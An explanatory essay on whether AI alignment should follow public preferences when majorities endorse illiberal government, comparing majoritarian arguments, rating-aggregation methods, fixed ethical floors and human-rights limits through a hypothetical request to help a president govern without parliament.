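# Aligning AI to public preferences when publics endorse illiberal government

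## How public opinion reaches an AI system, and what counts as illiberal government

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with human intentions, preferences and moral constraints. The technical problem is how to build a standard of behaviour into a machine, and the normative problem is what that standard should be. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that data about people's choices cannot settle the normative problem, because people can be mistaken. Gabriel also asked how anyone could choose a standard for a world of competing moral views without simply imposing their own.

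One answer is to ask the public. An AI system's alignment target is the source from which its standards come: user ratings, say, or a public vote, or a rulebook that a company's staff wrote. The case for a public source starts from disagreement, and Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reconstruct it like this. Reasonable people differ deeply about right and wrong, and nobody can show for certain that one moral theory is true. So nobody can defend a system's rules by proving them correct. But if everyone whom the rules affect has had a say in them, the rules have a political justification that can stand in for the missing theoretical one. (Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough by itself, and lean towards mixtures of expert judgement and public input.)

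Publics do not always favour democratic government. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports that most people surveyed across 24 countries called representative democracy a good way to govern, yet large shares in many countries were open to nondemocratic alternatives. A developer who takes standards from the public may take in some of those preferences too, and how many end up in the AI system depends on how public opinion reaches it.

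### Ratings, votes and surveys

Most human input reaches an AI system as ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as arguably the most common approach to alignment. RLHF begins with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a score that predicts how much people will like it. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

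The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. The formula suits raters who broadly agree and sometimes make mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters want different things, the training amounts to preference aggregation, or combining many people's rankings, votes or ratings into one collective ranking or decision. If the data are complete and the reward model is free to give every response its own score, the scores rank responses exactly as a Borda count would. The Borda count is a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of preference aggregation, and it scores each response by the average share of raters who prefer it to a rival picked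 at random.

Suppose a prompt asks whether a country would be better off under a leader who can ignore parliament, and raters see one essay in favour, one balanced and one against. Fifty-one per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 49 per cent put the balanced essay first, the critical one second and the favourable one last. An essay's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each rival. The favourable essay scores 0.51, because 51 per cent prefer it to each of the others. The balanced essay wins with 0.745, because 49 per cent prefer it to the favourable one and all of them prefer it to the critical one.

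Yet a bare majority liked the favourable essay best. The result breaks the majority criterion, which says a rule should select any candidate that more than half the voters put first. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard from voting theory to AI systems. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce each comparison to the option most raters chose and discard the size of the margin. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise wins, and on the same ballots the favourable essay wins both its contests and ranks first. So a majority's preference for strong leaders may or may not reach the model, depending on how developers cleaned the data. The raters are also only a small group of evaluators, and the model has to generalise from them to the rest of the public.

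A constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language that a developer uses to train or guide a model. It states the standards openly, and anyone can write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) based the constitution in *Collective Constitutional AI* on the views of 1,002 American adults, a sample that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own, casting 38,252 votes in all. The researchers kept the best-supported statements, up to 95 distinct ideas (the number in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had written for its own models), and trained a model on the result.

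*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule. That is roughly right, although the experiment's scoring method, group-aware consensus, lets one dissenting group block a statement that most people like. The exercise was public because of who voted. Steingrüber and Baum stress that RLHF and constitutions are only ways of installing standards. Experts could supply the ratings for RLHF, and a referendum could supply the constitution.

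Researchers can also train a model to answer opinion surveys as a population does, without asking people about AI. They usually measure the results against the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs whose seventh wave covered 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that such training brought models' answers closer to those of real populations, but worked less well on questions left out of the training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a narrower approach, which retrains models on the personas, or imagined respondents, that they had imitated worst. Of the three routes, this one conveys opinions about government most directly, because the surveys ask about government.

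*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism in AI models. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does, so if 40 per cent of a country approve of army rule, the model gives an approving answer four times in ten.

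Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributional model will repeat common opinions more often even when they are harmful. They count an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, subject to possible top-down restrictions such as safety. A model that presents the range of reasonable views would therefore include army rule wherever enough people support it, unless someone writes a restriction that excludes it. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a steerable model offers.

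### Democracy with and without limits

Everyday talk of democracy often doesn't distinguish electoral democracy from liberal democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines electoral democracy as requiring free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, open competition between parties, reasonable freedom of speech and association, and elected officials who actually hold power. Liberal democracy also limits whoever wins, through a legislature and courts that check the executive and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. The report comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries largely on expert judgement. It counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with only 7 per cent of the world's people living in liberal democracies.

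Authoritarian governments can hold elections. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* distinguishes closed autocracies, where citizens cannot choose both the chief executive and the legislature in multi-party elections, from electoral autocracies, where they can but lack the freedoms that would make the choice meaningful. The boundaries between categories are a little arbitrary. For example, Zambia once moved from autocracy to democracy in the data when its score had barely changed.

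"Illiberal" here describes government without checks on its power, whether or not it holds elections. Illiberal majoritarianism is support for an elected leader unrestrained by courts, opposition or minority rights. People with this outlook may still care a good deal about voting. An authoritarian option is a survey or ballot option that removes the checks, typically rule by an unchecked leader or by the military. Pew counts those two as authoritarian, according to The Independent, which reports median support of 31 per cent across 24 countries.

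Surveys usually list rule by experts separately from other forms of government. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* separates it from autocracy and military rule, and finds it popular in many countries. The separation makes sense because rule by experts does not in itself free a ruler from the courts or put one person in charge, though it is hardly democratic to take decisions away from elected politicians. Liberal democracies already leave some decisions to experts, for example in independent central banks. Someone who likes the idea may want less party politics without objecting to legal limits on power.

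### Three ways to be "aligned" with an illiberal public

In a hypothetical country, 60 per cent of adults favour a leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can stop, and a developer advertises a model "aligned" with that public. "Aligned" could mean that the model voices the majority's view, that it helps people who act on that view, or that the majority sets the model's rules. An aide to the president then asks the model for a plan that would let the president govern without parliament.

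Voicing a public's opinion means speaking to the merits of a question. The model might reply that the legislature only gets in the way and still decline to write the plan, much as a newspaper can back a politician without drafting the decrees. A model can voice opinion in several ways. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four language models. Some prompts mentioned the user's country, others told the model to answer as a person from that country, and others asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

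For three of the four models, prediction brought the answers closest to the real survey. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, mentioning the user's country narrowed the gap by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. The models still had difficulty with questions about democracy. The differences matter to the aide's case because a model that predicts "most people here would approve" has reported an opinion without endorsing it.

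The model might help with the plan itself, working out how to fund the government without a budget vote and what to argue in court, while adding that the scheme is a bad idea. The views of the 60 per cent would then play no part in its help, because a model that simply follows instructions would write the same plan in a country where hardly anyone wanted a strong leader. Much also depends on the kind of plan the aide has in mind, since drafting a constitutional amendment for a referendum is very different from planning to lock the chamber's doors.

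A model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what it writes on request. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes, along with 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. Every model agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements but expressed such views much less often in the writing tasks. Those tasks did not require a particular viewpoint, so the result does not show how the same models would respond to an aide who explicitly asks for an authoritarian plan.

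When the public sets rules for a model, the majority decides how the model should treat requests of this kind, and its opinion on that may not follow from its opinion of presidents. The 60 per cent might vote that chatbots should stay out of politics, in which case the aide would get no help. A thoroughly liberal public might vote that chatbots should do whatever a user lawfully asks, and the aide would then get the plan with a careful enough request. The majority's preferences about government shape the model's conduct only if people vote for a rule that reflects them, such as a duty to help the head of state overcome obstruction. That rule would also bind the model in its dealings with the other 40 per cent, and it could remain in force after public opinion changed. Tomašev and colleagues, who simulated populations of people with personal AI assistants, warn of value lock-in, where an assistant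 tuned to its user's past values keeps steering the user back towards them.

### The difficulty, and four replies

Rule-setting raises the hardest problem. The public is consulted out of respect, because people should have a say in rules that affect them and no company or panel of experts should impose its values on them. A scheme justified this way has to settle what happens if people prefer to have less say. If the developer carries out that preference, the AI system helps end the practice that justified consulting the public. If the developer refuses, someone other than the public has decided what the public may ask for, which looks like the imposition the scheme was meant to prevent.

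One reply is to follow the majority anyway, on the ground that whoever overrules it has a weaker claim to decide. Another is to set limits on AI behaviour that public preferences cannot change. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), for instance, would require every model to be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, and would let values differ only once those requirements are met. A developer could instead discard some preferences before counting the rest, such as external preferences, which concern what other people should have, do or be allowed. Or the developer could require agreement across groups, so that the 60 per cent would need to win over a good part of the 40 before their rule took effect.

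## The case for following the majority

A developer who takes this position would follow the public on forms of government as on anything else. The people who have to live with an AI system should decide how it behaves. When discussion doesn't settle their disagreements, the more widely held view should prevail, because any other outcome gives extra weight to the smaller side or to the developer's own staff. A majority that wants a leader free of parliament may be making a mistake, but the developer has no special standing to correct it, and would not really be consulting people if it asked for their views and then dropped the answers it disliked.

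In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, on a question with two possible answers, simple majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result, treats every voter alike, treats both answers alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. So a developer who overrules 60 per cent of a country on a yes-or-no question must be counting some people for more than others or favouring one answer. Favouring one answer can be reasonable (many countries require more than a bare majority to amend the constitution), but someone has to justify it to the people who lose as a result. May's result does not extend to three or more options, where sensible rules can produce different winners, as the Borda count and the Copeland rule did with the three essays on strong leaders.

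### From disagreement to a vote

May's theorem assumes that the public should decide. Steingrüber and Baum reconstruct the argument for this assumption, which is that giving everyone affected a say makes up for the lack of proof that a rule is correct. People disagree about what is right, and also about whether moral questions have correct answers, whether those answers would be the same for everyone, and how anyone could find them.

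Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority from coercion to explain what would be wrong with imposing an unproven rule. A teacher with authority can give pupils a reason to do something by telling them to do it. Coercion restricts what people are free to do, and this is the more pressing worry with AI systems. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without giving orders. The people who chose the car's rules coerce the passenger, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling their bank account. Giving the public a say in the rules is supposed to make that coercion legitimate.

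The argument from coercion favours the public over a panel of experts only if four things are true. An AI system's rules must be able to coerce people. That coercion must be unjustified unless the public approves it. Public approval must be able to justify it. And experts must be unable to prevent or justify it themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four.

Whether a model's refusal coerces anyone depends on the user's alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can buy it in person or switch to another assistant is in the same position as someone whose local supermarket is vegan. That would change if shops took orders only through that assistant. If a chatbot refuses to help the president's aide govern without parliament, the aide can try another chatbot or hire a lawyer. The developer has coerced nobody, so the majority cannot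 cite coercion to claim a right to the plan.

The claim that coercion needs justification is a moral claim, made by people who say they are unsure about morality. Perhaps one can be surer of it than of most moral claims, as Steingrüber and Baum allow. But a developer may also be able to justify coercion without a vote, by using one of the rules philosophers have devised for acting under moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, the developer scores each action by the standards of each moral theory, weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the developer sees an 80 per cent chance that helping the aide is mildly good (+1) and a 20 per cent chance that it is gravely wrong (−10). The total is 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, so if declining scores zero, the developer should decline. A majoritarian will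 ask where these numbers came from, and why the developer's should count for more than the public's.

A vote may not justify coercion, because the features that make it democratic, such as giving everyone an equal say, rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reject. Someone who thinks that clerics or party veterans should decide does not accept that every vote should count the same. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure needs a justification before it can supply one. This is awkward for a developer who follows an illiberal majority, since that developer treats political equality as settled while leaving everything else open. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to regulate an AI system. Majority voting avoids this second problem because it can produce detailed rules without general agreement,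 but the outvoted then live under rules they rejected and have received only a vote in return.

Experts can prevent coercion by making sure that people always have several differently aligned AI systems to choose from. The hardest claims to establish for AI are that the rules coerce anyone and that experts cannot prevent this. Ordinary competition between models counts against both. The bootstrapping problem is a more fundamental objection, but elections have it too, and few people conclude that elections bind no one. The coercion argument is strongest where users cannot go elsewhere, such as when a model decides welfare claims or is the only one a government licenses.

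### Imposing values at home and abroad

Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion without relying on uncertainty. He argues, following the philosopher John Rawls, that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, because reasonable people disagree about value. Building the theory into AI would impose it on people who do not accept it, and if the technology were powerful, that could amount to domination. So he looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

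Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. Designers could look for principles that people in different traditions already accept for their own reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Or people could debate and vote. Gabriel notes that voting is often thought to lead to better decisions, and that giving everyone one vote treats them as equals. Under majority rule, more people also tend to live under rules they have endorsed.

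He adds that endorsement gives principles a binding force they would otherwise lack. This is the most useful point for a majoritarian because it applies even to wise rules, which a company can write without anyone's agreement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that come out of fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

A fair procedure need not be a majority vote. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, criticises AI developers in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), arguing that there is "no principled reason" to think a small group can settle what alignment means for everyone. Tang's example of a better way is a Taiwanese exercise in which 447 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, met in groups of ten to discuss AI-generated scam advertisements. The participants looked for ideas that people with different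 views could all find reasonable, which is a stricter test than winning a majority. New laws won unanimous support in parliament within months.

The charge of imposition is stronger when the company is foreign. If a Californian company overrides what most people in another country want, majoritarians can say that it is ruling that country from abroad. The people there cannot vote the company out, and its staff do not have to live with the results.

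The principle behind this charge is familiar from the ethics of war. In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1980) imagined an Algeria where revolutionaries promise democracy but create a repressive military and religious regime with deep roots in the country's culture. He then supposed that Sweden could put a chemical in Algeria's water supply that would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Walzer assumed his readers would far prefer the Swedish system, but still held that Sweden must not use the chemical. He argued that Algerians value their own religion and politics, and that foreigners' opinions cannot override this.

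A chatbot that millions of people consult every day, and that quietly moves them towards liberal opinions, would be a weak and slow version of the chemical. Refusing to draft the aide's plan is different, because it neither forces a change nor alters anyone's mind. Walzer even allows foreigners to argue that another country's government is illegitimate, so long as they do not go to war over it.

Walzer's argument is also a problem for those who want AI to follow the majority. He holds that self-determination happens through a people's own struggles and compromises, and he denies that foreigners can judge how strong the rival movements are. A foreign company that polls the public and builds the winning answer into a model bypasses those struggles and compromises too.

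### Whether majorities tend to be right

The arguments so far do not require the majority to be right, but some majoritarians also claim that large groups usually are. The classic support for this claim is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing correctly. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

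A majority can be very reliable even when each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Among 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. If each voter is right with probability p, the probability of this is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. If p is 55 per cent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

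If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 less than once in a thousand votes. The majority gets worse as the group grows because of how extra voters change results. Two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. In that case, the earlier votes can be treated as a tie broken by the last voter, who is right with probability p. The two new voters then turn a wrong result right with probability (1 − p) × p², and a right result wrong with probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger when p is above one half and smaller when p is below it, so each added pair makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and less likely in the second.

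To use Condorcet's jury theorem, a majoritarian has to show that voters are more likely than a coin toss to be right about the question at hand. Suppose 60 per cent of a country votes for an unchecked leader. People who disagree about whether this was wise will also disagree about whether the voters are good judges of forms of government. The theorem cannot resolve this disagreement, because it takes the voters' competence as given.

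Independence is also hard to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes but does not make their errors independent, because they share evidence and ways of seeing things. Suppose all voters rely on one broadcaster, which is accurate four times in five and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 35 per cent when it is misleading, or 55 per cent overall. Even an enormous electorate will be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because nearly every misleading broadcast produces a wrong majority. This matters a good deal where the government controls the news. Other jury theorems start from weaker assumptions and can support the conclusion that bigger groups tend to do better, but not that very large groups are almost certain to be right.

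Steingrüber and Baum add two objections. First, the theorem also applies to experts. A panel of eleven who are each right 70 per cent of the time reaches the correct answer about 92 per cent of the time, which is more often than the 101 voters but less often than the 1,001. Second, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a strong leader would reduce corruption is a question of fact, but it is less clear that there is a fact about whether people ought to live under one, so a majoritarian who began by doubting that moral questions have correct answers cannot easily claim that majorities find them.

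### What a consistent follower would accept

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of a country's people want a leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can stop. Anyone who thinks alignment means voicing the public's opinion would, to be consistent, have to let the model argue for such a leader, and for whatever else a majority believes, including about minorities.

Few people go that far. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. The interviewer, Tucker Carlson, asked whether he would be comfortable with an AI that was as against gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that there was "a version of that". He said that individual users should be free to hold such a view and that the model should not call them immoral for it, though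 it might suggest another way of looking at it. This would have the model tolerate a user's opinion, which is much less than voicing the majority's opinion itself.

If alignment means helping people act on the majority's view, the model writes the aide's plan. Whether it should also help the opposition defend parliament would depend on whether the majority objected. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it serves society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. Writing the aide a good plan would be direct alignment. Defenders of following the majority can cite the 60 per cent as evidence that the model is socially aligned too, but a headcount is a crude measure because the 40 per cent may stand to lose far more than the others gain.

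If the majority sets the model's rules, a duty to help the head of state overcome obstruction goes into the model's constitution once enough people vote for it. Bachmann and colleagues would extend collective control to earlier decisions about whether to build a system for a given purpose, what data it learns from and what its training rewards. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage. A strict majoritarian would have to let a 60 per cent majority vote to give the other 40 per cent less weight, or to stop consulting anyone, unless a majority has no authority to abolish majority rule.

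Most supporters of public input would not follow the majority on everything. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes that a representative public set the standards, but it rejects simple plurality voting as a "Tyranny of the Majority" and explores ways of combining preferences that protect minority views. Walzer respects communities but permits intervention against massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion. Altman speaks of "absolute bounds", such as not helping people to build biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reports that he and OpenAI's board have the final say on the company's rules.

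Gabriel thinks it may be necessary to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices "even if these practices command widespread support within a given society". He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor, a set of limits that public preferences cannot change, and point out that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms.

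These limits on following the majority differ widely. A ban on help with biological weapons would still allow the aide's request, and so would an exception for massacre, as long as the plan is only to govern without parliament. Gabriel's constraint would rule out the request if unchecked rule is oppressive in itself, but the 60 per cent deny that it is.

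## The case for fixed limits that no majority can change

Supporters of fixed limits on AI behaviour want them to hold however the public votes, because a limit that needed the agreement of the 60 per cent who want an unchecked leader would never apply to them. They argue that a popular view can still be false or harmful, and that most people, on reflection, want an AI system to be right, even though they tend to reward it for agreeing with them.

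### Competence within three constraints

The floor that Kazeev and Phan propose requires an AI system to be as competent as it can while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Competence means working out what is true and solving the user's actual problem. Developers should measure it by results where they can, so a business plan counts as good if the business survives, and medical advice counts as good if patients recover. The system picks the most competent response that meets all three constraints, and declines if there is none.

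A constraint rules out an option however much benefit it offers, whereas even a heavily weighted goal can be outweighed. Suppose a speech defending the president would be worth 10 points to the user with an invented statistic and 7 without it. If the developer deducts 2 points for a falsehood, the version with the statistic still wins, 8 to 7. A developer who treats honesty as a constraint excludes that version before comparing scores, even if it would be worth 1,000 points or 95 per cent of the country wanted it.

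Kazeev and Phan would still let the system help people persuade, for example by writing a sales pitch, but not by making up a customer's testimonial. They concede that users would abandon an assistant much stricter than the society around it, so they settle for standards that are somewhat stricter than the local norm and that developers can tighten later. The public therefore has some influence over how strictly the limits apply, but not over what they are.

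Proponents of fixed limits do not trust public approval to set them because people reward answers that feel right. The median respondent in rich countries, for example, underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and a model that learns from public approval will learn the same mistake. So each limit has a test that does not depend on approval. Developers can check accuracy with forecasting scores, and honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. They can judge lawfulness by how predictably and impersonally a country applies its rules.

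Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to adapt, both in surface matters such as language, formality and assumptions about diet, and in substantive ones such as how much weight career advice gives to family duty. They would let a value vary if no external benchmark shows one side to be plainly correct and a model could adopt either side without breaching the floor.

### Popular values that Kazeev and Phan would exclude

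Kazeev and Phan cite surveys to show what views a model would adopt if it followed local opinion. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority does. Majorities in much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality, and these countries have well over two billion adults in total. In several Muslim-majority countries, most people support religious penalties that include death for leaving Islam. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable.

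Some of their other figures describe conditions rather than values, and people can report conditions they hate. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, and 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

The floor also may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They expect it to stop a model from endorsing caste segregation, but a preference for marrying within one's caste is neither a factual error nor a lie, and acting on it breaks no law. The accuracy requirement does stop a model from telling a gay user that homosexuality is a disease, but the lawfulness requirement helps less because 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity.

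Where officials sell favours, paying for one is sensible, and each payment confirms everyone's belief that the system works that way. Kazeev and Phan regard such preferences as reasonable responses to bad institutions, but argue that a model should not adopt them because its fluent advice and ready-made scripts would help keep the system going. The same reasoning could apply to support for a strong leader. People whose courts are corrupt may have good reason to want a leader who can ignore those courts, but a model that helped them would make honest courts less likely. Kazeev and Phan argue from economic history and do not measure the effect in any AI system.

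### Legitimacy and cultural bias

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that a floor lacks democratic legitimacy by arguing that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They also doubt that the alternative is very democratic, because a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever raters a company could afford to hire, and few outsiders can see what those raters taught it. A written floor is at least public, and they want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

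The second reply works well against ordinary RLHF but not against a referendum. The first reply shows that a majority can choose badly. A majoritarian can accept this and still insist that even wise rules need public endorsement. A right to challenge the floor does not provide that endorsement if someone else decides whether the challenge succeeds. Kazeev and Phan say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor, but the 60 per cent elect none of the people who run them.

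A second objection is that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are Western values presented as neutral ones. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from within a tradition. They argue that the floor is special because of how it is checked. One can check accuracy against reality and competence against outcomes, but can learn a population's view of gender roles only by asking. They also argue that true beliefs and predictable rules make nearly any goal easier to reach, whatever one's culture.

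Being testable without reference to public opinion is not enough to justify a rule, however. A government could also score a model on how closely its advice follows a sacred text. The argument that almost everyone needs accuracy and predictable rules is more convincing, because it gives people with very different aims a reason to accept them. This argument is stronger for accuracy than for predictable law, which is less useful to a ruler who benefits from arbitrary power and to supporters who expect to be on the winning side.

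### When an illiberal government is lawful and popular

None of these survey examples is about forms of government, and the floor does not mention elections, free speech or the rights of an opposition. The floor's effect on an illiberal government depends on how one defines the rule of law. Kazeev and Phan define it as predictable, uniformly applied rules that bind both citizens and the state, and they say it can be measured without judging the content of any particular statute.

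That is enough to rule out the cruder versions of the aide's plan. The model could not forge evidence against a judge, arrange bribes for members of parliament or falsely tell voters that the opposition had withdrawn. It also could not help the president defy a court order while the constitution still gives the courts final authority.

Suppose instead that the president proposes a constitutional amendment that ends judicial review, and plans a lawful referendum on it. The aide asks the model for a draft. Kazeev and Phan say that AI should not help users gain "arbitrary power", and the amendment would leave the president's power unchecked, so perhaps the model should decline. But they describe their immediate claim as narrow: AI should not erode legal predictability. The amendment might leave contracts, taxes and criminal law as predictable as before. They cite Singapore and Hong Kong, neither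 of which fits the definition of a liberal democracy, as places whose institutions enforce anti-corruption rules uniformly.

One-party states that publish their laws and apply them to everyone are an even harder case. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require falsehood. A developer may comply with the first kind, reading the law as narrowly as possible and disclosing the omission where that is legal. When a law requires a falsehood, no response can satisfy both the law and the floor, so the developer must obey or leave the market. Under the floor, a model could omit banned opposition newspapers from its answers, but it could not falsely call their editors foreign agents. This protection matters because many governments rely on such lies, but it would not stop a government from lawfully hiding its critics.

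Requiring lawfulness could even restrict a government's opponents more than its officials. A dissident who wants help distributing a banned newspaper plans to break the law, while the censor looking for copies does not. Kazeev and Phan say that respecting the rule of law does not mean obeying every statute, and that most lawbreaking is self-interested rather than civil disobedience. But they do not explain how a model should recognise an unjust statute, and predictability is not a reliable test because a government can enforce an unjust law consistently.

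### Floors built on human rights

A fixed floor of rights could name the missing protections directly. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes freedom of expression and assembly, a fair hearing before an independent court, and periodic and genuine elections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that alignment researchers already draw on the Declaration, and cites the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. With these rights as a floor, a model would have grounds to refuse to help the censor or to help with the amendment that frees the president from the courts, even if the government acted lawfully and 60 per cent of the country approved.

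*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) argues that human rights law might suit this purpose because UN treaties, and the comments that expert committees publish on them, have legal force and settled methods of interpretation that do not depend on what any population prefers. The project tests whether models can find the violations in a factual scenario and connect them to the right sources of law. The test measures knowledge, which a model needs in order to respect fixed limits, but a model could identify every right that the aide's plan violates and still write the plan.

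A foreign developer accused of imposing its own values can also cite treaties. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and the vote. A company that refuses to help one of these states abolish elections is holding that state to its promise. This is a better answer than Kazeev and Phan's appeal to external benchmarks because it rests on consent, but the consent came from governments, some of them unelected. It is also unavailable in countries that have not joined, such as China, which signed the covenant but did not ratify it.

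Human rights law also allows exceptions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend many rights, including free expression and voting, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, though never the ban on torture. An aide could claim that such an emergency exists. The model, or whoever writes its rules, would then have to judge whether the claim was true and whether the measures went further than necessary. A country normally leaves those questions to its courts and parliament.

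A developer also has to choose which rights to include. *Utilitarianism and human rights* (Gibbard, 1984) described the hope that standards accepted in liberal democracies would gain recognition everywhere, although only a minority of people lived in such countries. Its examples include freedom from slavery, cruelty and arbitrary imprisonment, and freedom of religion and expression. Limits that covered only those examples would protect the editor of an opposition newspaper but would not guarantee an election that the opposition could win. Adding a right to such elections would give more protection against authoritarian rule, but it would also conflict directly with what supporters of that rule want.

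Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that public support for a discriminatory policy does not make it just. But he also warns that a model may favour rights and tolerance because of the texts it learned from, the people who rated its answers or its safety training, and that anyone who calls such a model unbiased treats one historical morality as the standard for judging all others. A developer who adopts fixed human-rights limits should therefore defend them as a moral position. This does not weaken the case for them, because majority rule is also a moral position.

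### When rights conflict with what everyone prefers

A majoritarian might accept rights only as long as they never frustrate a wish that everyone shares. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that rights cannot be guaranteed to meet this condition. He started from personal matters, such as the colour of someone's walls or whether they sleep on their back, where the person concerned should have the final say even if most of the community disagrees. His best-known example is about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same argument applies to reading an opposition newspaper.

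Suppose there is one copy of the paper, and at most one of two people, a loyalist and a dissident, will read it. The loyalist thinks it is harmful and wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the dissident enjoy it. The dissident wants to read it, but would rather the loyalist read it, since the loyalist has more to learn.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
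| Loyalist | Nobody reads it | The loyalist reads it | The dissident reads it |
| Dissident | The loyalist reads it | The dissident reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each person should have the final say over his own reading. "Nobody reads it" and "the loyalist reads it" differ only in what the loyalist does, so his preference decides, and it ranks "nobody reads it" higher. The dissident's preference likewise ranks "the dissident reads it" above "nobody reads it". Both people would rather have the loyalist read the paper than have the dissident read it, so respect for unanimous preference, which economists call the weak Pareto principle, ranks "the loyalist reads it" above "the dissident reads it".

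These three rankings form a cycle. The loyalist reading the paper ranks above the dissident reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the loyalist reading it. Any choice therefore breaks one of the conditions. Giving the paper to nobody overrides the dissident's right, and making the loyalist read it overrides the loyalist's right. Letting the dissident read it respects both rights but goes against a preference both people share.

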